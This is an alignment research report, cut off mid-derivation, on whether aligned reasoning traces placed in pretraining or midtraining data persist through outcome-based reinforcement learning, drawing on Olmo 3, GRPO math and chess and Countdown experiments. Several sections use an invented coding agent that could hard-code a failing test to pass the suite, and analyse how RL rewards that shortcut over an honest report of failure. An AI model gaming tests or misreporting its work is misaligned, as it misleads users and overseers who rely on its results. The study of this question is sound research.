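# Aligned reasoning traces in pretraining, and whether they survive reasoning reinforcement learning

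## How reasoning models are trained, and where aligned traces can enter

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can be thousands of words long. Developers train the model in stages. It first learns to predict text, starting with a very large general collection and then moving to a smaller, selected one. It then learns to respond to requests, first by imitating worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and a program rewards correct attempts.

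Alignment training, the effort to make a model act as its developers and users intend, mostly happens late in this sequence. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as general capability first and safe behaviour afterwards. Developers could also start earlier by adding traces to the text-prediction data that show how they want the finished model to reason. In an aligned reasoning trace, the reasoner honestly states its real reasons and weighs harms, rules and the user's interests before concluding. It is uncertain whether any of this reasoning would survive the last stage, which often rewards only correct answers.

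### Predicting text

Commercial laboratories seldom publish their full training recipes, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data and code for every stage of training a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The amounts below are for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A token is the unit of text a model reads, either a short word or a piece of a longer one.

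| Stage | Data | Training signal | Amount in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, scientific papers, code, mathematics, encyclopedias | Predict the next token | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Better web text, synthetic mathematics, code and questions, instructions, reasoning traces | Predict the next token | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with worked traces and answers | Predict the tokens of the response | 2.27 million examples |
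| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse response | Favour the better one | 200,000 prompts |
| Outcome-based RL | Prompts alone; the model writes the responses | Score of the result | About 105,000 prompts |

Pretraining and midtraining share one loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position t, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. A token assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one assigned probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The sum weights every token equally, so if the text contains a reasoning trace, the model is trained to predict each token of the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

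A model at the end of these stages is a base model, which continues text and has not yet been trained to be an assistant. The boundary between pretraining and midtraining is partly a matter of convention. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term "midtraining" has no agreed definition and reportedly comes from an OpenAI job advertisement of mid-2024. This report uses the working definition from *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which is a phase on more specialised data, still mixed with general text, that is longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining. Its size varies considerably. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, used 8 trillion tokens for pretraining and 3.2 trillion for midtraining, or 29 per cent of all the text-prediction data,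 if the extra training on long documents counts as midtraining. The same count gives about 2.5 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model.

Midtraining data already commonly includes reasoning traces. About 8.3 billion of Olmo 3's 100 billion midtraining tokens are traces that other language models wrote on mathematics, code, science and puzzles. Ettinger and colleagues included them to prepare the model for later reasoning training, and tested one draft of the mixture with and without its traces and instruction data. Including both raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

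Traces can enter even earlier, when a model is trained from scratch. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens. Reasoning data made up a fifth of the mixture and covered mathematics, code, science and general reasoning. The paper's findings about lasting effects therefore concern capability, and apply to aligned traces only by analogy.

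Zhao and colleagues used midtraining to improve safety. They started with 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary, had each base model write its own traces and supporting documents, and then trained the model on about 200 million tokens of this text. That is about 0.2 per cent the size of Olmo's midtraining mixture.

### Learning to respond

SFT uses the same kind of loss on different text. Each example is a prompt with a model response, and developers usually compute the loss only on the response. For Olmo 3, the responses and their reasoning traces came from two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. About 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples, or 4 per cent, have safety prompts, so safety reasoning enters the standard Olmo pipeline at this stage, after midtraining. Zhao and colleagues used a much smaller SFT set of roughly 10,000 examples and varied whether it contained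 only safety prompts, only general prompts, or half of each.

Many pipelines skip preference tuning. Olmo 3 includes it, using direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to favour a strong model's response over a much weaker model's.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the developers supply a prompt and a way to check the result, and the model writes the text it learns from. For mathematics in Olmo 3, a program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests. This is called outcome-based RL, or RL with verifiable rewards. The label doesn't fully fit Olmo 3, because a fifth of the prompts are general chat, where a second language model grades the response between 0 and 1.

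The most common algorithm in open work is GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model writes a group of responses: 64 in the original work, eight in the experiments of Akter and colleagues. Each response i gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

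Suppose four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation, as defined in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and that of each wrong answer −0.58, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) points to this weakness, noting that learning stalls when the sampled answers are too alike.

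For aligned traces, the most important detail is that the algorithm gives every token in a response, including the trace, the advantage of its answer. If a response with an advantage of +1 contains two thousand tokens of reasoning, training raises the probability of all of them, from false starts and careless remarks to the step that solved the problem. The reward depends only on the answer, so reasoning that takes the user's interests into account gets the same reward as reasoning that ignores them if both lead to the right answer. Training therefore strengthens or weakens the habit of considering those interests only to the extent that it correlates with correct answers.

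*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with one formula, in which both change the probability of tokens in some text in proportion to a coefficient. SFT uses text from the developers and a coefficient that is always 1, while GRPO uses text from the model and a coefficient that depends mainly on the advantage. GRPO can therefore directly strengthen only reasoning that the model already produces at least occasionally, so earlier training data can affect the outcome even when the reward ignores reasoning.

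Developers can alter the arrangement in ways that bear on persistence:

- The reward can cover the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a trained model scores each step of a solution. Outcome-based RL, by definition, leaves this out.
- A penalty can hold the model near its starting point. GRPO as first published subtracts a term for divergence from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT, with a weight of 0.04. Akter and colleagues set the weight at 0.001, and Ettinger and colleagues dropped the term to allow freer updates. A weak tether, or none, leaves more room for RL to undo what earlier stages taught.
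- The scaling can change. Olmo 3's version omits the division by the standard deviation, which gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight, so the four answers above would get +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. It also throws out groups in which all rewards are equal.

None of these adjustments to the scaling makes the reward any more sensitive to how the model reasoned.

### A trace and a document about the same event

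Early alignment data comes in two main forms, and much of the available evidence concerns the one that is not a trace. An invented case shows the difference. A coding agent has to repair a function and finds that it could pass the last failing test by writing a special case for it. An aligned trace might read:

> The user wants the date parser fixed so that the test suite passes. One test still fails because "30 Feb 2024" doesn't raise an error. I could check for that exact string and raise the error, and the suite would pass. But the parser would still accept 31 April, and the user would ship it believing it works. The test is meant to check whether it does. I'll check the day against the length of the month instead. If I can't get that working, I'll say the test still fails.

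An alignment document on the same event might read:

> A developer asked an AI coding agent to repair a date parser. With one test still failing, the agent could have passed the suite by checking for the test's exact input, but the fault would have remained until a customer reported it. Agents of this kind treat a test as information that belongs to the user, so it rewrote the validation instead.

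Under the next-token loss, training on the trace makes the model more likely to write such sentences after a request, in the same place where the finished model does its reasoning. Training on the document makes the model more likely to produce a description, which affects its conduct only if it applies what it learned about "agents of this kind" to itself. However, a document can state a general rule and the reasons for it, while a trace shows one application.

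Traces and documents also differ in layout. Zhao and colleagues stored their traces in the chat template, the markup that separates a user's request from the model's reply, and their documents as plain prose. Their documents fall between traces and general descriptions of how an AI behaves, because each one analyses a particular request under a fixed schema, with fields such as the task, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences. For the prompt "How do I give someone bruises?" the document covers the law on assault and what an answer would enable. The matching trace identifies the user's aim, notes that deliberately bruising someone counts as battery or assault, and ends with a decision to refuse.

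The chat template can itself lower benchmark scores. When Ettinger and colleagues put the special markers for chat turns into midtraining data, the model began to emit them in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.4 to 0. They attribute the drop mainly to the stray markers disrupting the program that extracts the answers. When the template used ordinary text instead, the score fell only to 46.0. An experimenter who adds traces in chat format has to rule out this kind of artefact before drawing conclusions about reasoning.

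### Three things that could persist

Persistence is how much of the difference made by early data remains measurable after later training. Measuring it requires a second model with the same later training and no early traces, because a single model's score can mislead. The Olmo 3 reasoning model with 32 billion parameters scored 65.3 on its developers' safety tests before RL, 68.8 after it, and 83.6 after they extended the same RL run. The list of RL prompts has no safety category. If someone had added aligned traces at midtraining, they might have taken the final score as proof that the traces lasted, even though the score would have risen without them.

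There is also the question of what to compare. The agent with the failing test could retain any of the following:

- **The style of reasoning.** Its traces still mention the user's interests, consider the shortcut and weigh the consequences.
- **The safe behaviour.** It still declines to special-case the test, whatever its trace looks like.
- **The honesty of the trace.** The grounds that it writes down are still the ones that drove its choice.

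These can easily occur separately. An agent could write two careful sentences about the user's interests and then special-case the test, keeping the style without the behaviour. It could fix the function properly after a terse trace that is only about code. Or it could write, accurately, that it will hard-code the answer because that is quicker. That trace is honest, and an observer could act on it, but the behaviour is bad.

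Experiments usually measure behaviour, most often through the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. A low rate is compatible with any kind of trace. Zhao and colleagues did filter their traces for "faithfulness", but they meant accurate use of the facts in the supporting document. Faithfulness in the stricter sense, the degree to which a trace states what actually drove the answer, needs separate tests. Their procedure does not establish it, because the base model wrote each trace with a reference answer already in its prompt.

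The question is which of style, behaviour and honesty, if any, still differs between a model with aligned traces in its early data and a model without them after both have gone through outcome-based RL. On one view, early data has a lasting effect because text prediction establishes patterns of reasoning that later training builds on and does not easily replace. On a second view, outcome reward overwrites these patterns because it does not depend on how a model reasons, so enough training will favour whatever reasoning earns the most reward. On a third view, early data mainly changes what the model learns from later alignment training, and may do little without such training. Since style, behaviour and honesty can change independently, someone could consistently hold the second view about style and the first about behaviour.

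## The case that early reasoning data lasts

Early reasoning data may last because outcome-based RL can reward only reasoning that the model itself produces. Text prediction sets how often that reasoning initially includes checking the work, trying another approach or considering the user. In the idealised mathematics, RL multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward, so two models with different habits can go through identical RL and still differ afterwards. If two ways of reasoning earn the same reward, the reward does not favour replacing the one the model already had.

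Taken literally, the claim that RL can only reinforce what a model already does is too strong, since a language model gives almost any text some small probability. The practical limit is how often a habit appears. If a share p of responses shows it, the chance that a group of G responses contains at least one example is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight responses, a habit found in one response out of a thousand appears at least once in 0.8 per cent of groups, and a habit found in one out of twenty appears in 34 per cent. Early data that raises a habit's frequency from one in a thousand to one in twenty therefore gives RL about forty times as many groups in which to reinforce it.

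### Reasoning data in pretraining

The fullest test of early reasoning data comes from Akter and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA. Their four models differed in the reasoning data that made up a fifth of the trillion tokens of pretraining text:

- The control had no reasoning data.
- The diverse model drew on a collection of 336 billion tokens, 56 per cent of it mathematics, 17 per cent code and the rest science and general reasoning. Its traces are short, about 550 tokens on average, and uneven in quality.
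- The narrow model drew on 1.2 million carefully selected examples, 71 per cent of them mathematics, with traces by strong models that average more than 10,000 tokens.
- The mixed model drew on both collections.

Right after pretraining, the control averaged 52.7 on tests of mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. The narrow model scored 55.0, and the diverse and mixed models both scored 64.1. Mathematics accounted for much of the difference: the diverse model scored 75.6 and the control 47.2.

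All four models then went through SFT on 4.8 million reasoning examples. When the examples came from the high-quality collection, the averages on a harder set of tests were 29.9 for the control, 37.3 for the narrow model, 46.7 for the diverse one and 51.0 for the mixed one. Only the control and the mixed model then received RL, one pass of GRPO over questions with checkable answers from several fields. Afterward, the control averaged 37.9 on eight tests and the mixed model averaged 56.7.

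The paper says this advantage compounds, growing from 9.3 points after SFT to about 19 after RL. But the 9.3 is an average over all three models with early reasoning data, while the 19 is the lead of the best one on a different set of tests. The lead is steadier when the same two models are compared on the same tests at both stages, using averages calculated from the paper's individual scores.

| | After pretraining | After SFT | After RL |
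|---|---|---|---|
| Control, four tests used at every stage | 47.2 | 60.7 | 58.4 |
| Mixed model, same four tests | 63.4 | 78.2 | 77.5 |
| Lead on those four tests | 16.3 | 17.5 | 19.1 |
| Lead on all eight tests used after RL | not tested | 20.8 | 18.7 |

The lead lasts, but whether it grows or shrinks during RL depends on which tests are used. The paper also reports a 39.32 per cent gain on AIME, a mathematics competition, after RL, but its own scores give an average lead of about 25 points (45.2 against 12.3 on the 2024 problems and 34.0 against 16.0 on the 2025 problems).

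RL also changed the scores very little here. On the eight tests, the control rose from 36.1 to 37.9 and the mixed model fell from 56.9 to 56.7. The experiment is good evidence that heavy SFT doesn't erase an early advantage in capability. It is much weaker evidence about RL, because an RL stage that hardly changed the scores had little chance to erase that advantage.

Akter and colleagues also tested whether the control could catch up with twice as much SFT. Its average rose to 34.0, still 3.3 points below the narrow model, the weakest of the three with early reasoning data. The paper reports a gain of 7.39 points from doubling, while Akter and colleagues' summary on NVIDIA's site reports 4.09. The smaller figure is the fairer comparison because it is measured from the control's score after a single round on the same high-quality data. Most of the remaining gap comes from code, where the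 doubled control scored 14.6 and the narrow model 24.8. In science the doubled control was slightly ahead. The diverse and mixed models, which led the doubled control by 13 and 17 points, therefore better support the claim that later training can't replace early data. The experiment doesn't show what four or eight times the SFT would have done.

The paper bases its advice on how to divide the data on two comparisons. In pretraining, diversity mattered more than quality, and the diverse model beat the narrow one by about nine points. Quality mattered more in SFT, where the three models with early reasoning data averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the high-quality collection and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the diverse one. Doubling the diverse data in SFT did not change the average and lowered the mathematics score by 4.9 points. Quality in pretraining did have a delayed effect: the mixed and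 diverse models were level before SFT but 4.25 points apart after it.

These SFT results also show that a poor later stage can erase the benefit of good early data, even for a skill that the training was meant to improve. The models with early reasoning data averaged 32.3 in mathematics after fine-tuning on the diverse collection, while the control scored 42.8 after fine-tuning on the high-quality collection.

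*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) reaches similar conclusions from a mathematical model of pretraining and post-training. In this model, diverse and balanced pretraining data creates abilities that stay hidden until post-training activates them. SFT works best with a small number of hard, well-chosen examples, and too many can weaken the abilities gained in pretraining. RL keeps improving with more data as long as the tasks aren't too difficult to learn from.

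NVIDIA has used the same idea in a production model, Nemotron 3 Nano. *Graduate-Level Science Reasoning Data with NeMo Data Designer* describes the science questions, traces and answers made for the model's pretraining, with the stated aim of preparing it for reasoning RL. The developers had a reasoning model, Qwen3-235B, write graduate-level questions inspired by passages from academic web pages. The same model then answered each question without seeing the passage. They separated the steps because they wanted traces with dead ends and changes of direction, which a writer who already knows the answer tends to leave out. By that reasoning, the safety traces of Zhao and colleagues, written with a reference answer in the prompt, may contain less real deliberation than they appear to.

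NVIDIA tested the collection by continuing the pretraining of an earlier 8-billion-parameter model for 18,000 steps, with the collection replacing 4 or 8 per cent of the data. Scores improved in science and also in mathematics and code. The account gives no comparison after RL, so it adds little evidence that early traces help later RL, though it does show that a large developer acts on that belief.

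### Pretraining and RL under control in chess

An RL stage that changes the model more is a better test of whether the effects of early reasoning data last, and chess makes such a stage practical to run. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then used SFT to teach each model to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. These traces contain only chess moves, not ordinary language. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. The study covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

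The results fit a simple formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

R is the share of puzzles a model solves on its first attempt. L is the model's loss at the end of pretraining, N is its number of parameters, and T is its number of pretraining tokens. C is the compute used for RL. The term f(L) is the score at a fixed reference amount of RL, and it is higher for models with lower pretraining loss. The term g is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds to the score, and it grows mainly with T.

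In the range that Shen and colleagues studied, models with more pretraining improved faster during RL, so they drew further ahead. If RL overwrote the influence of pretraining, the gap should have narrowed instead. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and final score also strengthened, from 0.93 at the lowest level of RL compute to 0.99 at the highest. The same pattern appeared in mathematics, across checkpoints of a billion-parameter language model taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. However, the formula describes models that still have room to improve. On easy puzzles, the stronger models' gains flattened as they approached a ceiling, so weaker models might still catch up there.

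The study also found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three. This is evidence against the strict version of the premise, that RL only sharpens existing preferences, although a move with a probability of a few per cent can still turn up in sampling. RL also made some wrong moves that the model already favoured on hard puzzles more likely, even though they earned no reward, so it can strengthen an inherited habit even when the habit is a bad one.

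These experiments varied model size and the amount of pretraining. All the models learned from the same kind of games, and RL rewarded the skill that the games had taught. The experiments are strong evidence that an early advantage in ability survives RL. Testing whether the effects of aligned traces survive would require comparing two models of equal ability that reason in different ways, which these experiments don't do.

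### Habits that RL strengthens and habits that it drops

Experiments that seed particular habits offer closer evidence. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) first compared two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, given the same RL on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both started with low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only 30. Before RL, Qwen's traces already contained more of four habits: checking intermediate results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

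The researchers then gave Llama these habits before RL by fine-tuning it on traces they had prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write. When the traces included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Placeholder text of the same length left it at 30 to 35 per cent, so extra tokens alone didn't explain the gain. Traces that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as traces with right answers.

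That part of the work teaches the habits through SFT just before RL, so it is indirect evidence about pretraining. In a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text that they had selected and rewritten to contain more of the four habits. Llama again matched Qwen's improvement under RL.

The most telling result for aligned traces is that whether a habit survived RL depended on both the habit and what else the model could do. When the seed data contained all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards. Each of the weakened habits survived when the seed data paired it with backtracking alone. Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another until one worked. It still checked its attempts but no longer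 put the checking into words.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, extended this work to eight kinds of puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Harder puzzles with more possibilities to search needed more backtracking in the seed traces. In Countdown, they also compared seed traces whose final answers were right, wrong or unreadable by the checker. The three models converged after RL, so the seeds didn't have to be correct. They did have to be coherent, because shuffling together pieces of traces from different problems harmed later RL.

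Cai and colleagues infer that RL depends more on the structure of seed traces than on whether their content is right. This is more encouraging for a developer who wants to plant a general procedure, such as stopping to check, than for one who wants to plant particular conclusions. The wrong answers in the seed data left no lasting deficit, presumably because RL penalised them, and RL could also penalise an aligned conclusion wherever it lowers the reward. RL improved the model even without seed traces, which weakens the claim that seeding is necessary.

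### How much later training makes a model forget

A habit can also last because later training never disturbs it. Older work found that neural networks trained on one task after another often lose the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Recent measurements on language models suggest that the losses are usually smaller than this work implies.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 models with the versions from which they were trained, on about a hundred sets of questions. Averages can hide forgetting, because new right answers make up for lost ones. The researchers therefore counted the share F of questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. Some of these changes come from lucky guesses, so they subtracted an estimate of chance:

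$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}(1-a_{\text{post}}),\ 0\right)$$

Here $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after, and k is the number of answer options. If a model scores 70 per cent both times on a test with four options, the formula gives 3 per cent as the share of all questions that would go from right to wrong by chance alone. If 12 per cent actually went from right to wrong, 9 per cent of all questions would count as forgotten.

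The study classes forgetting below 10 per cent as low and above 20 per cent as high. Reasoning training from base models generally caused low forgetting, though losses were moderate in general knowledge and high on questions about culture. Narrow training data caused more forgetting. Models trained heavily on code forgot a great deal, and their answers suggest that much of the loss was in their ability to follow instructions. Some failed to answer with a letter when the options contained numbers, and others put their answers inside code. A mathematics model trained with GRPO also followed prompts poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

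Harmon and colleagues point out that the answer to a question counted as forgotten may only have become harder to elicit. That distinction matters little for aligned reasoning, because a developer wants the model to weigh harms and state its reasons without a special prompt. In the clearest failures in this study, the models no longer did by default what the prompt asked.

Harmon and colleagues group SFT and RL together because they found similar forgetting under both. In a more controlled comparison, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found a large difference. Its experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and GRPO, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. As the models improved at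 the new task, those trained with RL kept nearly all of their earlier performance, while those trained with SFT lost a substantial part of it. The results may differ because Harmon and colleagues compared finished models whose developers had used different data and different amounts of training.

Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to how far training moves the model. They measure this distance on the new task as

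$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

where τ is the new task, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and π the model after. KL divergence is zero when two models give every response the same probability, and grows as they diverge. The distance predicted forgetting under both methods. A simple curve explained 96 per cent of the variation in a small image experiment and 71 per cent in the language models.

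The image experiment shows why RL tends to change a network less than SFT does. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Shown a 4, it can answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. SFT trains the network towards an arbitrary choice of valid answers, even if it was already right. RL rewards every valid answer equally, so the network can keep the ones it already tended to give. When SFT used the valid labels closest to the network's existing preferences, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. The small size of the change therefore protects old behaviour, and RL usually keeps the change small but doesn't guarantee it.

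This is the best argument that an aligned style could survive a reward that doesn't measure it. If traces that consider the user are right exactly as often as traces that don't, the reward doesn't systematically favor either kind, just as it doesn't favor one even digit over another. But the same finding implies more forgetting when RL moves a model further. Long training runs without a penalty for divergence, such as Olmo 3's, could move it much further than these experiments did.

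### When the reward doesn't pay for the habit

Nearly all of this evidence concerns reasoning that helps a model get the right answer. Akter and colleagues put mathematics and code reasoning in the pretraining data, then rewarded correct answers in related fields. Backtracking helps solve Countdown, and a better grasp of chess helps solve chess puzzles. Honesty and caution may not be rewarded at all, and how far the evidence applies to them depends on how they relate to the reward.

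The inference is safest where aligned reasoning overlaps with good problem-solving. Much of the aligned trace about the date parser is verification, which RL strengthened in Gandhi's experiments. If hidden tests include other impossible dates, such as 31 April, the careful solution also gets more reward than the special case. Then a concern for whether the code works, learned from such traces, could last for the same reason that backtracking does.

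On a mathematics problem, a sentence about what the user needs probably has no effect on the answer. Shenfeld's result suggests that such sentences would tend to stay. Two of Gandhi's results suggest otherwise, since subgoals faded when the model had other habits that earned more reward, and Qwen's written checks disappeared once it could do without them. Even a small disadvantage might be enough to remove these sentences. Akter's RL runs had a context length of 8,192 tokens, and under a limit like that, every sentence about the user's interests takes up room that the solution might need, so RL can select against a style even when the reward has no term for it.

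RL on mathematics and code never samples responses to harmful requests, so any change in how a model refuses them has to spill over from other prompts. The low forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues measured on unrelated tests gives some reason to expect this spillover to be small. Their truthfulness benchmark covers common misconceptions, though, and doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests or states its real reasons. The amount of data also differs. A fifth of a trillion tokens, or 200 billion, is about a thousand times the amount of text in the safety midtraining of Zhao and colleagues, whose study directly tests whether safe behaviour survives.

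The most relevant evidence on the honesty of traces comes from another chess study. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model in different ways before RL. When SFT taught the model to name the best move directly, RL produced the strongest play, but the reasoning was inconsistent with the chosen move. When SFT taught it sequences of several moves, play was comparable and the reasoning agreed with the move. The seed data therefore affected whether the reasoning matched the move, with little difference in playing strength. This evidence is indirect, because the seed data was used in SFT, and because agreement with the move is a weaker standard than honesty, since a trace can support the chosen move and still leave out what led to it.

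None of these studies uses early data to teach a habit that lowers the reward, but honesty sometimes lowers it. Suppose the agent can't make the date parser work and reports that one test still fails, as it said it would in its trace. If the reward depends only on the test suite, that response gets 0, while one that hard-codes the "30 Feb 2024" case gets 1. Early data can make the honest report more common at the start of RL, but whenever both responses appear in the same group, GRPO makes the report less likely and the shortcut more likely.

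## The case that outcome-based reinforcement learning overwrites it

Rewarding a shortcut over an honest report of failure once hardly changes a model, but this can happen a great many times in an RL run, and each time pushes the model in the same direction. On the second view, these small changes add up until the reward determines how the model reasons, and the habits it learned from early data matter only at the start of RL.

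The mathematics of RL supports either a mild or a severe version of this claim, depending on how strongly a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and whether training can make each way of reasoning more successful. The mathematics covers only the prompts used in RL, so any effect on harmful requests needs a separate argument.

### What survives under a penalty

Let $\pi_0$ be the model before RL, x a prompt, z a reasoning trace and y the answer. The reward r(y) depends only on the answer. RL with a penalty looks for the model π that maximises

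$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where β sets the price of moving away from $\pi_0$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best π. Add a constant λ that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative for each response to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(z,y\mid x)}{\pi_0(z,y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

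Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(z,y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(z,y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.2, the factor is about 148 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula from the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics through control theory to RL.

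Adding up the responses that contain one kind of trace, A, and those that contain another, B, shows what happens to the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(A\mid x)}{\pi_0(B\mid x)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid A]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid B]}$$

If a kind of trace succeeds with probability p, its average factor is $1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}$. The share of aligned traces therefore rises if they succeed more often than the alternative, falls if they succeed less often, and stays the same if both succeed equally often.

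Suppose that half of an agent's traces attempt a real repair and admit failure if it doesn't work, while the other half look for a shortcut past the tests. The aligned traces earn the reward 60 per cent of the time and the shortcut traces 90 per cent. With β = 0.2, the average factor is 89.4 for aligned traces and 133.7 for shortcut traces, so aligned traces fall from 50 to 40 per cent of the total.

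That loss is modest, and a weaker penalty hardly increases it. As β approaches zero, the formula keeps only right answers and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Initially, 30 per cent of all responses were aligned and successful and 45 per cent were successful shortcuts, so aligned traces made up 40 per cent of the successes. In this version, RL filters the model's existing behaviour, and much of an early habit survives even when it makes success less likely.

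The filter assumes something unrealistic, however. At the optimum in this example, aligned traces succeed 99.6 per cent of the time, up from 60. The model would have to learn to produce only those honest repairs that work. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, make the opposite assumption, that each pattern of reasoning k has a fixed success rate $p_k$ and RL can change only how often the model chooses it. The optimum is then

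$$\pi^*(k\mid x) \propto \pi_0(k\mid x)\,e^{p_k/\beta}$$

and the share of aligned traces falls to 18 per cent. Under this assumption the strength of the penalty matters a great deal. The table gives the share of aligned traces at the optimum, starting from 50 per cent. Of the three values of β, 0.04 is the setting in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 the one that Akter and colleagues used.

| Success of aligned and shortcut traces | β | Share if success can rise within each kind | Share if success rates are fixed |
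|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.2 | 40.1% | 18.2% |
| 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.04 | 40.0% | 0.06% |
| 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.001 | 40.0% | Practically zero |
| 0.89 and 0.90 | 0.2 | 49.7% | 48.8% |
| 0.89 and 0.90 | 0.04 | 49.7% | 43.8% |
| 0.89 and 0.90 | 0.001 | 49.7% | 0.005% |

If success rates are fixed and β = 0.001, a one-percentage-point disadvantage in success rate is enough to eliminate aligned reasoning. The space its extra sentences take up could create a disadvantage that large.

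Real training probably falls between the two assumptions, since models get better at carrying out a given approach. But there is reason to expect more concentration than the filter implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model can't exactly reproduce a distribution that contains every right answer in its original proportions and no wrong ones, but can easily learn to give one right answer nearly all the time. The paper makes the qualitative prediction that when β is small, training tends towards a few reliable outputs, because any gain in success outweighs closeness to the starting model.

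Changing the form of the penalty may not help much either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a penalty that reverses the order of the two models in the KL divergence, which punishes a model for abandoning anything that it used to do. The share left for everything except the best strategy is still at most

$$\frac{\beta\,(1-\nu)}{\Delta}$$

where ν is the best strategy's starting share and Δ is its lead in reward over the next best. In the example with β = 0.001, this leaves aligned traces at most 0.17 per cent.

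GRPO doesn't optimise exactly this objective, because it also rescales rewards within each group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the corresponding result for GRPO, showing that under mild assumptions the probability of success converges over repeated updates to a level above the reference model's. This confirms that training favours successful traces, but it doesn't show how the successes divide between kinds of trace.

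### What happens without a penalty

Some developers leave the penalty out, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. In an idealised version of this case, each update multiplies the probability of a pattern by $e^{\eta p_k}$, where η is the step size. After t updates, the log-odds between aligned and shortcut traces are

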